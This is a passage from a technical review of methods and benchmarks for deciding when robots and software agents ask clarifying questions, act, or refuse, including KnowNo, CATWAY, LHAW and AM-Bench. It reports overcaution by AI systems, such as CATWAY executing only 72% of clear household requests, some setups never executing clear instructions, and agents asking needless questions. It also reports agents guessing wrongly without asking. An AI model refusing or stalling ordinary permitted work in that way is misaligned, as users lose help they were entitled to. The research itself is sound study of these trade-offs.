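4. Act or ask. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing step.

The method uses single-letter answers because a language model usually gives a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, so comparing whole sentences would favour short plans. When Ren and colleagues tried whole-sentence scores on instructions with vague numbers, the robot had to ask every time, compared with 79% of the time with letters.

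### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of past cases in which somebody has recorded the right option. Let *f*(*y*) be the model's confidence in the right option *y*. Each case gets the score

*s* = 1 − *f*(*y*)

A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer. With *N* cases and an acceptable error rate *ε*, the program sorts the scores and takes the *k*-th smallest as the cut-off *q̂*, where

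*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q̂*.

With 400 cases and an error rate of 15%, the cut-off is the 341st smallest score (401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.7, options with a confidence of at least 0.3 stay in the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.2, the robot heats the plastic bowl without asking.

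The method guarantees that

P(the right option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − *ε*

This holds because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when its score is ranked with the other 400. The chance that it falls in the first 341 places is at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

The proof doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. A poor model often gives the right option a low confidence, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. The share of correct plans in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%.

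The 85% is also an average over all the calibration sets someone might have collected. About one in a hundred sets of 400 cases would give a threshold that keeps the right option less than 81% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate more strictly, so that they can be 99% sure of reaching 85% with the one set they have. For 400 cases, this means using roughly the 357th score instead of the 341st, so the robot asks more questions.

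### Several steps and several right answers

A task with several steps needs a different calculation. If each of three steps had an independent 85% chance of keeping the right option, all three would keep it only 61% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and score each task by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If those confidences were 0.8, 0.35 and 0.6, the task's score would be 0.35. If the lowest-scoring step passes a threshold, the others do too, so the robot can apply the same threshold at every step and still reach its target for the whole task.

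Sometimes more than one option is acceptable, as when the speaker wants a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite. Calibration then uses the acceptable option with the highest confidence, so if the model gives the Coke 0.45 and the Sprite 0.40, the score used is 0.45. The guarantee is that, at least 85% of the time, the prediction set will contain the acceptable option with the highest confidence.

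But the guarantee doesn't prevent needless questions. With a threshold of 0.3, both sodas stay in the set, and the robot asks which one to bring although either would do. If the model had given the Coke 0.7 and the Sprite 0.15, the robot would have brought the Coke without asking. Whether the robot asks depends on how much more probability the model gives one drink than the other, not on how much the speaker cares which one she gets.

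The paper's own examples show that such a bias can help or harm. For "Bring me something to drink", any of three drinks was acceptable and only the bottled tea stayed in the set, so the robot rightly didn't ask which to bring. For "Put the soda in the drawer", only the top drawer stayed in the set, so again the robot didn't ask. Ren and colleagues attribute this narrow set to the model's bias towards top drawers. The speaker did mean the top drawer, but the experimenters had chosen it at random, so the robot was correct only by luck.

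For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires the person to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest. The robot therefore lists the options in order of confidence and asks her to take the first one that suits her. Someone who doesn't mind which soda she gets may well pick the second one listed, a case the proof doesn't cover.

### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in a simulator, where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. They made the instructions unclear in three ways and ran 200 trials of each kind, with a target of 85% success. All the main results in this section come from PaLM 2-L, a 2023 model.

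| What is unclear | Example | Options kept, on average | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | "receptacle" for a bowl | 1.18 | 18% |
| The number | "a few blocks" | 2.17 | 79% |
| The position | "next to the green bowl" | 2.23 | 69% |

KnowNo came closest to the 85% target overall. One alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. It missed the target more often because the model's confidences weren't accurate. Another alternative had the language model write out the possible options directly and succeeded in only 35% of the trials with unclear positions. A third ran 20 versions of the prompt and counted the answers. This worked well at some settings but took 20 times the computation, and sometimes none of the 20 answers was right.

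The researchers then used two real robots. One sorted toy food onto two plates to match a simulated person's tastes, but the model had information about only some of those tastes. The other worked in an office kitchen with drawers, bins and a microwave. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted Simple Set until it produced as many correct plans as KnowNo. "No Help" always carries out the option with the highest confidence.

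| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set for the same share of correct plans, and both did far better than No Help, a robot that never asked. KnowNo still needed a person's help in most trials. In the kitchen, it asked 67 questions per 100 tasks and produced 25 more correct plans than No Help, or about 2.7 questions for each extra correct plan. Many of the tasks were deliberately unclear, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less often.

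The 87% score also gives the robot credit for the person's knowledge. A plan counts as correct if the right option is in the set, because the person is assumed to pick it. A robot that always offered all five options would score 100%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on several conditions that a home may not meet. One is that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, so a threshold set in one office kitchen carries no guarantee in another with different objects and people who phrase requests differently. Ren and colleagues suggest calibrating with the robot's own user. Labelling 400 cases took them about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

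The labels must record what the speaker wanted. If an annotator marks the Coke as the only right answer although the speaker would accept either drink, some of the calibration scores will be too high, and the robot will ask for help more often than it needs to. The person it asks must also answer truthfully and correctly.

KnowNo's language model works only from a text description of the kitchen. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the description lists one bowl and the instruction appears unambiguous. In the food-sorting task, the detector often confused peanut butter with a meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting such items on the table together. The robot can also fail to carry out a correct plan. Its movements in the kitchen succeeded about 86% of the time, which explains why it completed only 76% of tasks although 87% of its plans were correct.

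Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average success rate. If half the instructions are clear and the robot always gets them right, it can fail on 30% of the unclear ones and still reach 85% overall. It could also make most of its mistakes on dangerous requests, because bringing the wrong drink and starting a fire each count as one error.

### Reasoning from past examples

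KnowNo can ask unnecessary questions because the model's confidence doesn't reflect how unclear the task is. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) try to make that confidence more accurate before applying the threshold. They start with 400 practice tasks for which people have marked the valid options, and have a language model write an explanation of why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar practice tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task before it chooses.

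The researchers tested two versions with GPT-4 Turbo on kitchen tasks that emphasised safety. One used conformal prediction with a target of 85%, and the other asked the model directly for its answer, without any guarantee.

| Method | Right option included | Asked | Asked on clear tasks | Wrong when it didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
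| Introspective, direct answer | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The explanations removed most of the needless questions. The table can't be entirely right, because if the direct version never asked about a clear task, its 67.5% leaves at most 65 clear tasks out of 200, but the paper gives another method a rate of 1.3% on clear tasks, which would need at least 74. Still, the gap between 51.3% and 6.4% is too wide for such an error to explain. The version without a guarantee did best on nearly every measure, so choosing a formal guarantee means accepting worse average performance, at least with this model.

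Liang and colleagues also disagree with Ren and colleagues about the microwave. Ren and colleagues want the robot to ask whether to heat the plastic bowl or the metal one. Liang and colleagues count asking as a mistake, because only the plastic bowl is safe to microwave and that makes the instruction clear. Liang and colleagues are right if the speaker just wants her food heated and both bowls hold the same thing. If the bowls hold different food, the robot still needs to know which food she wants, even though it shouldn't offer to microwave the metal bowl.

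The method doesn't solve the problem of the two sodas, because the robot still asks whenever more than one valid option remains. The count of needless questions covers only tasks with one valid option. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration assumes only one option is right. They tried a version that allows several, but it worked less well because it kept too many options.

### When a question is worth asking

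Counting the remaining options can't tell the robot whether the choice between them matters. For that, it has to compare the cost of asking with the cost of guessing. As in the weighted rule, *pᵢ* is the probability that the speaker meant reading *i*. Let ℓ(*a*, *i*) be the loss from action *a* if she did. If the robot acts now, the smallest loss it can expect is

*A* = min over *a* of Σ *pᵢ* ℓ(*a*, *i*)

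Now suppose that a question costs *c*, that her answer settles which reading she meant, and that the robot can then act without any loss. Asking costs *c* in total, so it is worthwhile when

*A* > *c*

For the two bowls, let *p* be the probability of the likelier one and *L* the loss from heating the other. The best guess has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. If *p* is 0.8, the robot should ask when the mistake would cost more than five times as much as the question. (The earlier rule for high stakes compared guessing with doing nothing.)

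This rule handles the sodas correctly. A speaker who would accept either drink loses nothing whichever she gets, so *A* is 0 and the robot never asks, even if the model is split evenly between them. The rule also gives the answer that Liang and colleagues want for the metal bowl, because the speaker loses nothing if the robot heats the plastic one when both hold the same food. But the robot has to estimate how much the speaker cares, which KnowNo doesn't require.

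A question is worth less if the answer may be wrong. If the speaker misunderstands and gives a wrong answer with probability *w*, the robot should ask only when

*c* + *wL* < (1 − *p*)*L*

Wrong answers make asking less useful, which is a reason for robots to choose questions that people find easy. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 1, a mistake carries a penalty of 10, and the robot is 87% sure of its guess. Guessing has an expected penalty of 1.3, so asking is better if the answer is certain to be right. If 5% of answers are wrong, asking has an expected penalty of 1.5, and the robot should act on its guess. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) select the visual feature to ask about based on how well it separates the candidates and how easily a person can answer. They argue that hard questions lead to uncertain or incorrect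 answers, and then to more questions.

If the speaker can correct a mistake afterwards, *L* is only the time and effort needed to correct it. Swapping a Sprite for a Coke takes a few seconds, so guessing is often better than asking, but this reasoning doesn't apply to mistakes that can't be undone, such as starting a fire.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR. A language model lists what the user might want, predicts how the user would answer a possible question in each case, and estimates how much the answer would improve the agent's plan. The agent asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Many earlier methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty the most. Asking "Coke or Sprite?" reduces uncertainty a lot when the odds are even, but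 the answer doesn't improve the plan if the user likes both.

On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored around 6% higher than an agent that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, when users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, so longer reasoning alone doesn't improve decisions about when to ask. Language models simulated the users in these tests, and real people may be less patient or less clear.

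### Acting, asking or refusing

A robot should refuse some instructions, such as a request for something dangerous or for a bowl that isn't in the house. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a method that chooses among executing, asking and refusing. The method estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to this table.

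| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is 93% likely to be clear and 7% likely to be unsafe. The expected loss is 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 for executing it and 0.93 + 0.07 × 2 = 1.07 for asking, so the robot asks. If the instruction were instead 7% likely to be ambiguous, the expected loss would be 0.35 for executing it and 0.93 for asking, so the robot would execute it. KnowNo can't distinguish these cases because its threshold doesn't depend on what could go wrong.

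An operator who cares more about safety can change the numbers in the table without retraining anything. But the numbers are preferences, and Derner set them without asking anyone who runs such a robot. The table also has no penalty for asking about an ambiguous instruction, although the speaker takes just as long to answer that question as any other. If every question carried a penalty of 1, the robot would execute a possibly ambiguous instruction once it was 80% sure that the instruction was clear, instead of 83%.

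Derner's definition of ambiguity excludes indifference, because an instruction counts as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different actions. The test therefore leaves out cases from Ivanova and colleagues' kitchen collection in which the choice is between interchangeable tableware, since a sensible assistant would just pick one. Excluding these cases is better than labelling the choice of mug a preference, but it also means that the test doesn't show whether the method can recognise indifference.

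CATWAY estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once. A simple statistical model, fitted on 432 household instructions, combines the results into four probabilities. Derner tested the method without further adjustment on new household instructions, on two other kinds of robot work (a factory cell and indoor deliveries) and on TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home instructions written by other researchers. The figures are average losses per instruction over three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step.

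| Method | Household | New robot work | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal prediction on the ten answers | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY clearly beat the prompts on household instructions, but it was given labelled examples and the prompts weren't, and it needs eleven model answers per decision instead of one. On the other two sets, there was no significant difference between CATWAY and conformal prediction, even though conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the setting changes and doesn't account for how serious each error is. Weighing the seriousness of errors explicitly makes decisions easier to inspect and adjust, but these results don't show that it makes them better in unfamiliar settings.

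CATWAY didn't execute any of the 142 unsafe instructions, even after a scripted user replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." Several simpler methods, including conformal prediction, also executed none. But CATWAY's caution extended to ordinary requests, and it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the prompt that asked for a decision.

Such a method can easily become too cautious. When Derner used the ten classifications alone, two of the six model set-ups never executed a clear instruction. Their ten answers were nearly always the same, so the result depended on how much probability the method assigned to a unanimous answer. If it assigns 87.5% to "clear" and divides the rest equally, the small share for "unsafe" gives asking a slightly lower expected loss than acting, and the method asks every time. At 90% it acts every time. Adding the ratings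 avoided this problem because they can differ even when the classifications are the same.

The evidence has other limits. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using a rule that relied only on calibration data, but designed both the variants and the rule after seeing test results. One person checked the labels, many of which an AI model had drafted. The test covered only the decision about each written instruction and involved no robot movement.

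### Learning to ask by trial and error

The methods so far add a decision rule to an existing language model. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to ask as part of doing the task. In its Ask-to-Act task, a simulated robot is told "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups, and the user wants a particular one. The robot sees only what its camera shows, so it has to search the rooms before it can tell whether it needs to ask.

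At each step, the model either asks a question or picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the sink or picking up an apple. It may ask about an object's appearance, location or size, and the user answers yes or no. If the robot has found two red cups, a white one and two green ones in different places, it can ask whether the user wants a green cup and then whether that cup is on the kitchen counter, and two yes answers are enough to identify the cup.

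The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. Writing a rule that recognises a good question is difficult, so they used another language model instead. This second model had information about where everything was and which cup the user wanted. It listed the intermediate goals and the best sequences of questions for each task, and the training program used these lists to reward individual steps.

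The trained model succeeded more often than all the alternatives, including GPT-4o with prompting alone. The margin was 40.3% in new homes and 19.1% on tasks that needed more questions than any in training. When training rewarded the intermediate goals but not the questions, the model performed close to random, so in this experiment at least, practice at fetching objects didn't teach it to ask.

The user in Ask-to-Act always wants one particular object, so training doesn't teach the robot that some people would be happy with any cup, and a user who can answer only yes or no can't say so. The robot's skills also always worked, which kept the test focused on decisions but left out the failures that lowered KnowNo's results in a real kitchen. Unlike KnowNo, the trained model has no guarantee of how often it will be right.

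### Policies that barely need the instruction

Ramrakhya and colleagues call their model a vision-language-action model, a term more often used for policies that directly control a robot's movements. Such policies have become common, and 2026 research suggests that many would be poor at noticing an unclear instruction because they can often complete their tasks without the instruction.

*LangForce* (2026) compares an ordinary policy of this kind with one that receives only the images. In three of the four parts of LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks described earlier, each scene goes with a single task. The policy without instructions succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of its attempts on those parts, nearly as often as the ordinary policy. On the fourth part, where one scene fits several tasks, it succeeded in 9.8% of its attempts, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary policy.

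*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for π0.5, which was trained with instructions and then tested with blank ones. It succeeded in 31.6% of attempts on the part of LIBERO that varies the objects, but in only 5.8% on the part where a scene fits several tasks. With the correct instructions, it succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on both. These figures show that π0.5 needs an instruction when a scene fits several tasks. They don't show how it uses the instruction, so they aren't enough to establish the paper's claim that π0.5 doesn't follow the meaning of instructions.

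If a policy can work out the task from the scene, an unclear instruction won't make it hesitate. Success in such a scene is therefore weak evidence that it understood the words. Derner also cites a 2025 study by Hsieh and colleagues, which found that these policies tend to act on impossible requests. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the policies' internal signals with over 99% accuracy, even though their behaviour hardly changed. This is hopeful because a designer might use such signals to decide when a robot should ask for help, but the experiment compared prompts such as correct and blank ones, which are much easier to tell apart than clear and ambiguous ones.

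For now, the simplest solution is to have a language model decide, before the movement policy starts, whether to ask for help. KnowNo's kitchen robot already worked this way in 2023. But the language model must be able to judge its own limits well. *CLARA* (2026), which adds clarifying questions to models that handle images and text, reports that without specific guidance these models overestimate their ability to connect vague commands to what they see. Its developers haven't yet extended it to robots working in the real world.

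A robot can also look around before it asks. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, present a robot that responds to "I'm thirsty" by exploring an unfamiliar room for cups and drinks. If it finds only one drink, it doesn't need to ask which to bring. If it finds several, only the speaker can say whether it matters which one it brings.

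## Measuring whether an agent asks when it should

Agents that can ask for help sometimes guess when they should have asked, and sometimes ask when they could have gone ahead. Scoring only task completion reveals some of the bad guesses but none of the needless questions, so researchers have built benchmarks that use deliberately unclear instructions and record what the agent does.

### Making a clear task unclear

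In LHAW, Pu and colleagues start with tasks from three existing benchmarks for software agents. A language model marks the pieces of information in each instruction. For each piece, it estimates how badly the task would go wrong without it (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The best pieces to remove have a high value of

criticality × (1 − guessability)

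In one task, the instruction is to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue (#87CEEB) and centre all the values. The model can delete the colour, leaving "Change the background color of top-header cells", or replace it with the vaguer "a specific shade of blue".

The success check doesn't change, so the agent still has to produce sky blue. It can learn this by asking a simulated user, a second language model that has the original instruction and a list of the missing details. The simulated user supplies a missing detail if the agent asks about it, and otherwise tells the agent to use its own judgement.

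Pu and colleagues call a shortened instruction outcome-critical if agents that can't ask for clarification fail every time, and benign if they reliably infer the missing information.

Starting from existing tasks saves the work of writing new checks. Pu and colleagues also select tasks that agents can complete, or at least half complete, when the instruction is clear. A drop in success is then more likely to come from the missing information than from a lack of skill.

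### What to count

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 40 of which are unclear unless the user answers a question. Each agent in the table can ask at most one question per task. It completes the task if the instruction or the user's answer makes the goal clear, and otherwise guesses, correctly one time in four. The selective agent asks in 32 of the 40 unclear tasks and in 6 of the 60 clear ones. All the counts are invented.

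| Measure | Always asks | Never asks | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked when needed | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Asked when not needed | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Right decision about asking | 40% | 60% | 86% |
| Number of questions | 100 | 0 | 38 |
| Success when the user answers | 100% | 70% | 94% |
| Success with asking switched off | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Success when nobody answers and the agent waits | 0% | 70% | 56% |

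The agent that always asks scores highest if the evaluator looks only at success with answers. It gets six more tasks right than the selective agent but asks 62 more questions. The extra questions are worthwhile only if the burden of each one on the user is less than about a tenth of the value of a completed task.

An evaluator can also measure success without answers in two ways, which give different results. If the evaluator switches asking off, all three agents have to guess and score the same. If the agents can ask but nobody replies, the agent that never asks scores highest.

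Pu and colleagues also divide the gain in success by the number of questions. In the example, the agent that always asks gains 0.30 successes per question, and the selective agent gains 0.63. But an agent that asked only one question, in an unclear task, would gain 0.75 on average and still fail most of the other unclear tasks. Similarly, in their results, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model on one set of tasks, although asking raised its success rate by only 4.8 percentage points. Gain per question is therefore useful only alongside the total gain.

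### Robots in kitchens and other rooms

For AmbiK, Ivanova and colleagues randomly assembled 1,000 kitchens from a list of more than 750 items. One language model wrote a clear task for each kitchen, another made it unclear, and people checked the results. For example, "Fill the glass food storage container with honey" becomes unclear without the word "glass" if the kitchen also has a plastic container.

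A question counts as correct only in the preference cases. By this standard, a robot that never asks makes the right decision in 79% of the 2,000 tasks, because only 420 call for a question. Ivanova and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each type of task separately. The table shows how often some of their robots asked. LofreeCP is a form of conformal prediction that uses repeated answers instead of the model's internal probabilities.

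| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal robot | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

None of these robots asked noticeably more often about preferences than about clear tasks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. An evaluator needs both kinds of task, because LofreeCP with Llama 2 looks nearly perfect on preferences alone. The results also depend on which tasks are used. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 never asked in AmbiK but asked in about 85% of cases on KnowNo's own kitchen tasks.

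Ivanova and colleagues also report how often a method kept more options for the unclear task than for its clear twin. They write that only LofreeCP reached 10%, but their results show 40% for KnowNo with Llama 3 and 44% for LofreeCP. Even 44% is hard to interpret, because a method that kept a random number of options would often keep more for the unclear task by chance. The evaluator should subtract the share of pairs in which the clear task got more.

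Their conclusion that relying on a model's first choice isn't enough looks doubtful. They base it on the robot that never asked, which matched none of the intended keywords. But that robot also matched none in the clear tasks, while another method that also proposes a single action matched 69% of them with GPT-4. A fault in the set-up or the scoring seems a more likely explanation for the robot's result.

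In Ambi3D, Ding and colleagues test an earlier step, which is whether a model can tell that an instruction is ambiguous in a given room. About 52.5% of their instructions are ambiguous. The rest include deliberately tricky cases, such as "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs, only one of which is by the window.

Without special training, the best of ten existing models was right 64.2% of the time about whether an instruction was ambiguous. A system that Ding and colleagues built to gather views of each candidate object reached 66.2%. With only the words of the instruction, that system scored 54%, hardly better than calling every instruction ambiguous, so the wording alone helped it little.

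Some models were strongly biased toward one answer. LLaVA-NeXT-Video recognised 98% of the clear instructions but no more than 6% of any ambiguous type. LLaVA-Video recognised at least 88% of every ambiguous type but only 21% of the clear instructions. A robot that used LLaVA-NeXT-Video to decide when to ask would almost never ask, while one that used LLaVA-Video would ask most of the time, even when the instruction was clear.

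Training on examples from Ambi3D raised the ten models to between 77% and 83% in rooms they hadn't seen. Some of that gain may come from learning how the instructions were written, since a language model wrote about a third of them specifically to be ambiguous. Ambi3D also doesn't score what the robot does next. A model can label "the cup" correctly and still ask a useless question, or ask when any cup would do.

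Sometimes the user has already answered the question an agent would ask. *REI-BENCH* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) puts household instructions at the end of a conversation and replaces the names of objects with vaguer expressions, so that "put a heated potato in the sink" becomes "put a heated one in the sink". Its 2,700 examples cover nine levels of difficulty, which combine three degrees of vagueness with three kinds of conversation: complete, containing misleading names, or also missing some details.

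Success rates fell by between 7.4 and 36.9 percentage points. The paper gives these drops as percentages, but those that can be checked against its error rates are differences in percentage points. A planner built on Llama 3.1 8B completed 46.9% of tasks when the user named the objects throughout, 30.1% when only the final instruction was vague, and 22.1% when most of the conversation was vague too. The share of attempts in which it missed the right object rose from 22.6% to 53.9%.

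These planners couldn't ask questions, so REI-Bench measures how well they use the conversation. Often they wouldn't need to ask, because the user has just mentioned the potato. When Jiang and colleagues had the model restate the instruction in plain terms before planning, its success rate rose by 6.5 points on average. The models were small ones from 2024, chosen because they could run on a robot. Larger models' success rates may fall less when instructions are vague.

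### Long tasks for software agents

LHAW, released in February 2026, contains 285 shortened instructions. Of these, 100 come from MCP-Atlas (which tests online tool use), 85 from TheAgentCompany (the simulated software company), and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro (which tests code repair). A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Tasks and model | Original | Shortened, can't ask | Shortened, can ask | Asked |
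|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

(The paper describes the last column as the share of runs with a question, but its other counts imply lower figures, such as 63% for Opus on MCP-Atlas.)

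Answers helped most on MCP-Atlas, where the average success rate over five models rose from 44% to 73%. On TheAgentCompany it rose only from 30% to 37%, compared with 66% on the original tasks. Part of the shortfall seems to come from poor questions. A language model that reviewed the conversations flagged too few questions in 26% of the runs in which an agent asked something, and in 48% of such runs that failed. It most often flagged agents for asking several things in one message, but this may not be a fault, since a busy person may prefer one message to three.

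Pu and colleagues' results also give some idea of how many questions were needless. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs with outcome-critical instructions and in 58% of runs with benign ones. When the researchers had it write a plan first, those rates rose to 77% and 88%. Planning seems to have made the model ask more often without making it more selective, though there were only 15 benign instructions.

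Whether an agent needs to ask on an "outcome-critical" task depends on the agent. Without asking, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical code repairs and GPT-5.2 solved none. Counting every run without a question as a mistake on these tasks would penalise Sonnet even when it had worked out the answer.

AM-Bench, from October 2026, separates the kinds of missing information more systematically. Huang and colleagues wrote six unclear versions of each task, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the clear instruction is to give an exact count of the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the instruction is to give a suitable summary, and when the goal is missing, the instruction identifies the file but not what to produce.

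They ran every version three times with each combination of model and controlling software, 20,160 runs in all. Nobody answered the agents' questions. Instead, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. If an agent asked a question, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and software on the clear version:

*J′* = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

*J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, *C* is 1 if the agent asked, and *F* is the average success on the clear version. The table gives the observed success rate, then the estimate. With full instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

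| What is unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% → 31.6% | 12.5% → 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% → 34.4% | 19.4% → 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% → 36.8% | 0.0% → 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, because agents were more likely to notice that they had no definite task. They rarely asked about constraints, and an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists.

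The estimate favors agents that ask poor questions, because it assumes that any question, however pointless, gets the agent all the missing information. It also assumes that the agent then works as well as it would have with a clear instruction from the start.

How an evaluator treats questions also changes the ranking. NullClaw, one of the four controlling programs, asked in 26.6% of runs on unclear tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the others. It came 2.3 points behind Codex in observed success but 6.4 points ahead in the estimate. Leaving questions unanswered and reporting only the success rate will therefore favour programs that guess.

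The two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether vague wording or missing information does more harm. In AM-Bench, agents did worse with missing information than with ambiguous wording in all three categories. But Pu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19% of TheAgentCompany instructions with a vague phrase and on 30% of those with the detail deleted. They suggest that agents tend to guess confidently and wrongly when they read a phrase like "the file", but may notice when a detail is missing. Both results can be right, because AM-Bench's ambiguous versions often leave the right answer among the visible candidates, while "the file" may give the agent nothing to choose from.

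### When only the original task counts

All these benchmarks judge the agent on a task it was only partly shown. This is fair when the missing detail is something any user would care about, such as which employees to pay. It is less fair in the spreadsheet task, where the instruction "Change the background color of top-header cells" allows any colour. An agent that makes the cells yellow has followed the instruction, but it fails because the checker accepts only sky blue.

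Pu and colleagues try to filter out shortened instructions that have become different tasks. They use a language model to look for cases where all the runs reach the same answer and that answer satisfies the shortened instruction. This works for the request to find all users, because there is only one complete list of users. The filter is weakest when the user might be indifferent, so it could easily miss the spreadsheet task. Three agents might choose three different colours that all satisfy the shortened instruction, and because their answers wouldn't match, the filter would keep the task as outcome-critical.

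AmbiK has the same problem. A language model wrote "glass" into the clear version of the honey task, though no one wanted the honey in a glass container, so a robot that chooses the plastic one gets no credit for the choice. When instructions have two equally reasonable readings, an agent that doesn't ask will match the clear task about half the time, however good its judgement.

Whether repeated runs reveal this guessing depends on how they are scored. Suppose an agent picks one of two readings at random in each run. The chance that at least one of three runs matches the original is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, but the chance that all three match is only 12.5%. An agent that always picks the same reading scores 50% on average by both measures. LHAW's main score, at least one success in three, is therefore higher for an agent whose guesses vary. Huang and colleagues report that, across the unclear versions,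 Codex succeeded at least once in 36.1% of cases and all three times in 9.7%.

The designers have reasons for keeping the original. Huang and colleagues want all seven versions of a task to face the same checks, so that a change in the score comes from the instruction. They also say that waiting for an answer can be right, even though the task stays unfinished. Pu and colleagues prefer observed failures to a linguist's opinion about which instructions are unclear, and deliberately focus on missing information instead of competing interpretations. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that a request like "Bring me something sweet" may have several good outcomes, but leave such requests out.

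These are good reasons to use the original as one reference, but it doesn't have to be the only one. An evaluator could also separately report attempts whose outcome fits another reasonable reading of the shortened instruction. This would distinguish an agent that made the header yellow from one that deleted the sheet.

A stronger test would use the same unclear instruction for two different original requests, one for the glass container and one for the plastic one. A robot that always picks glass would succeed in only one of the two runs, while a robot that asks could succeed in both. The evaluator could add a third run in which the user has no preference, and count a question there as unnecessary.

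### Telling the agent that something is missing

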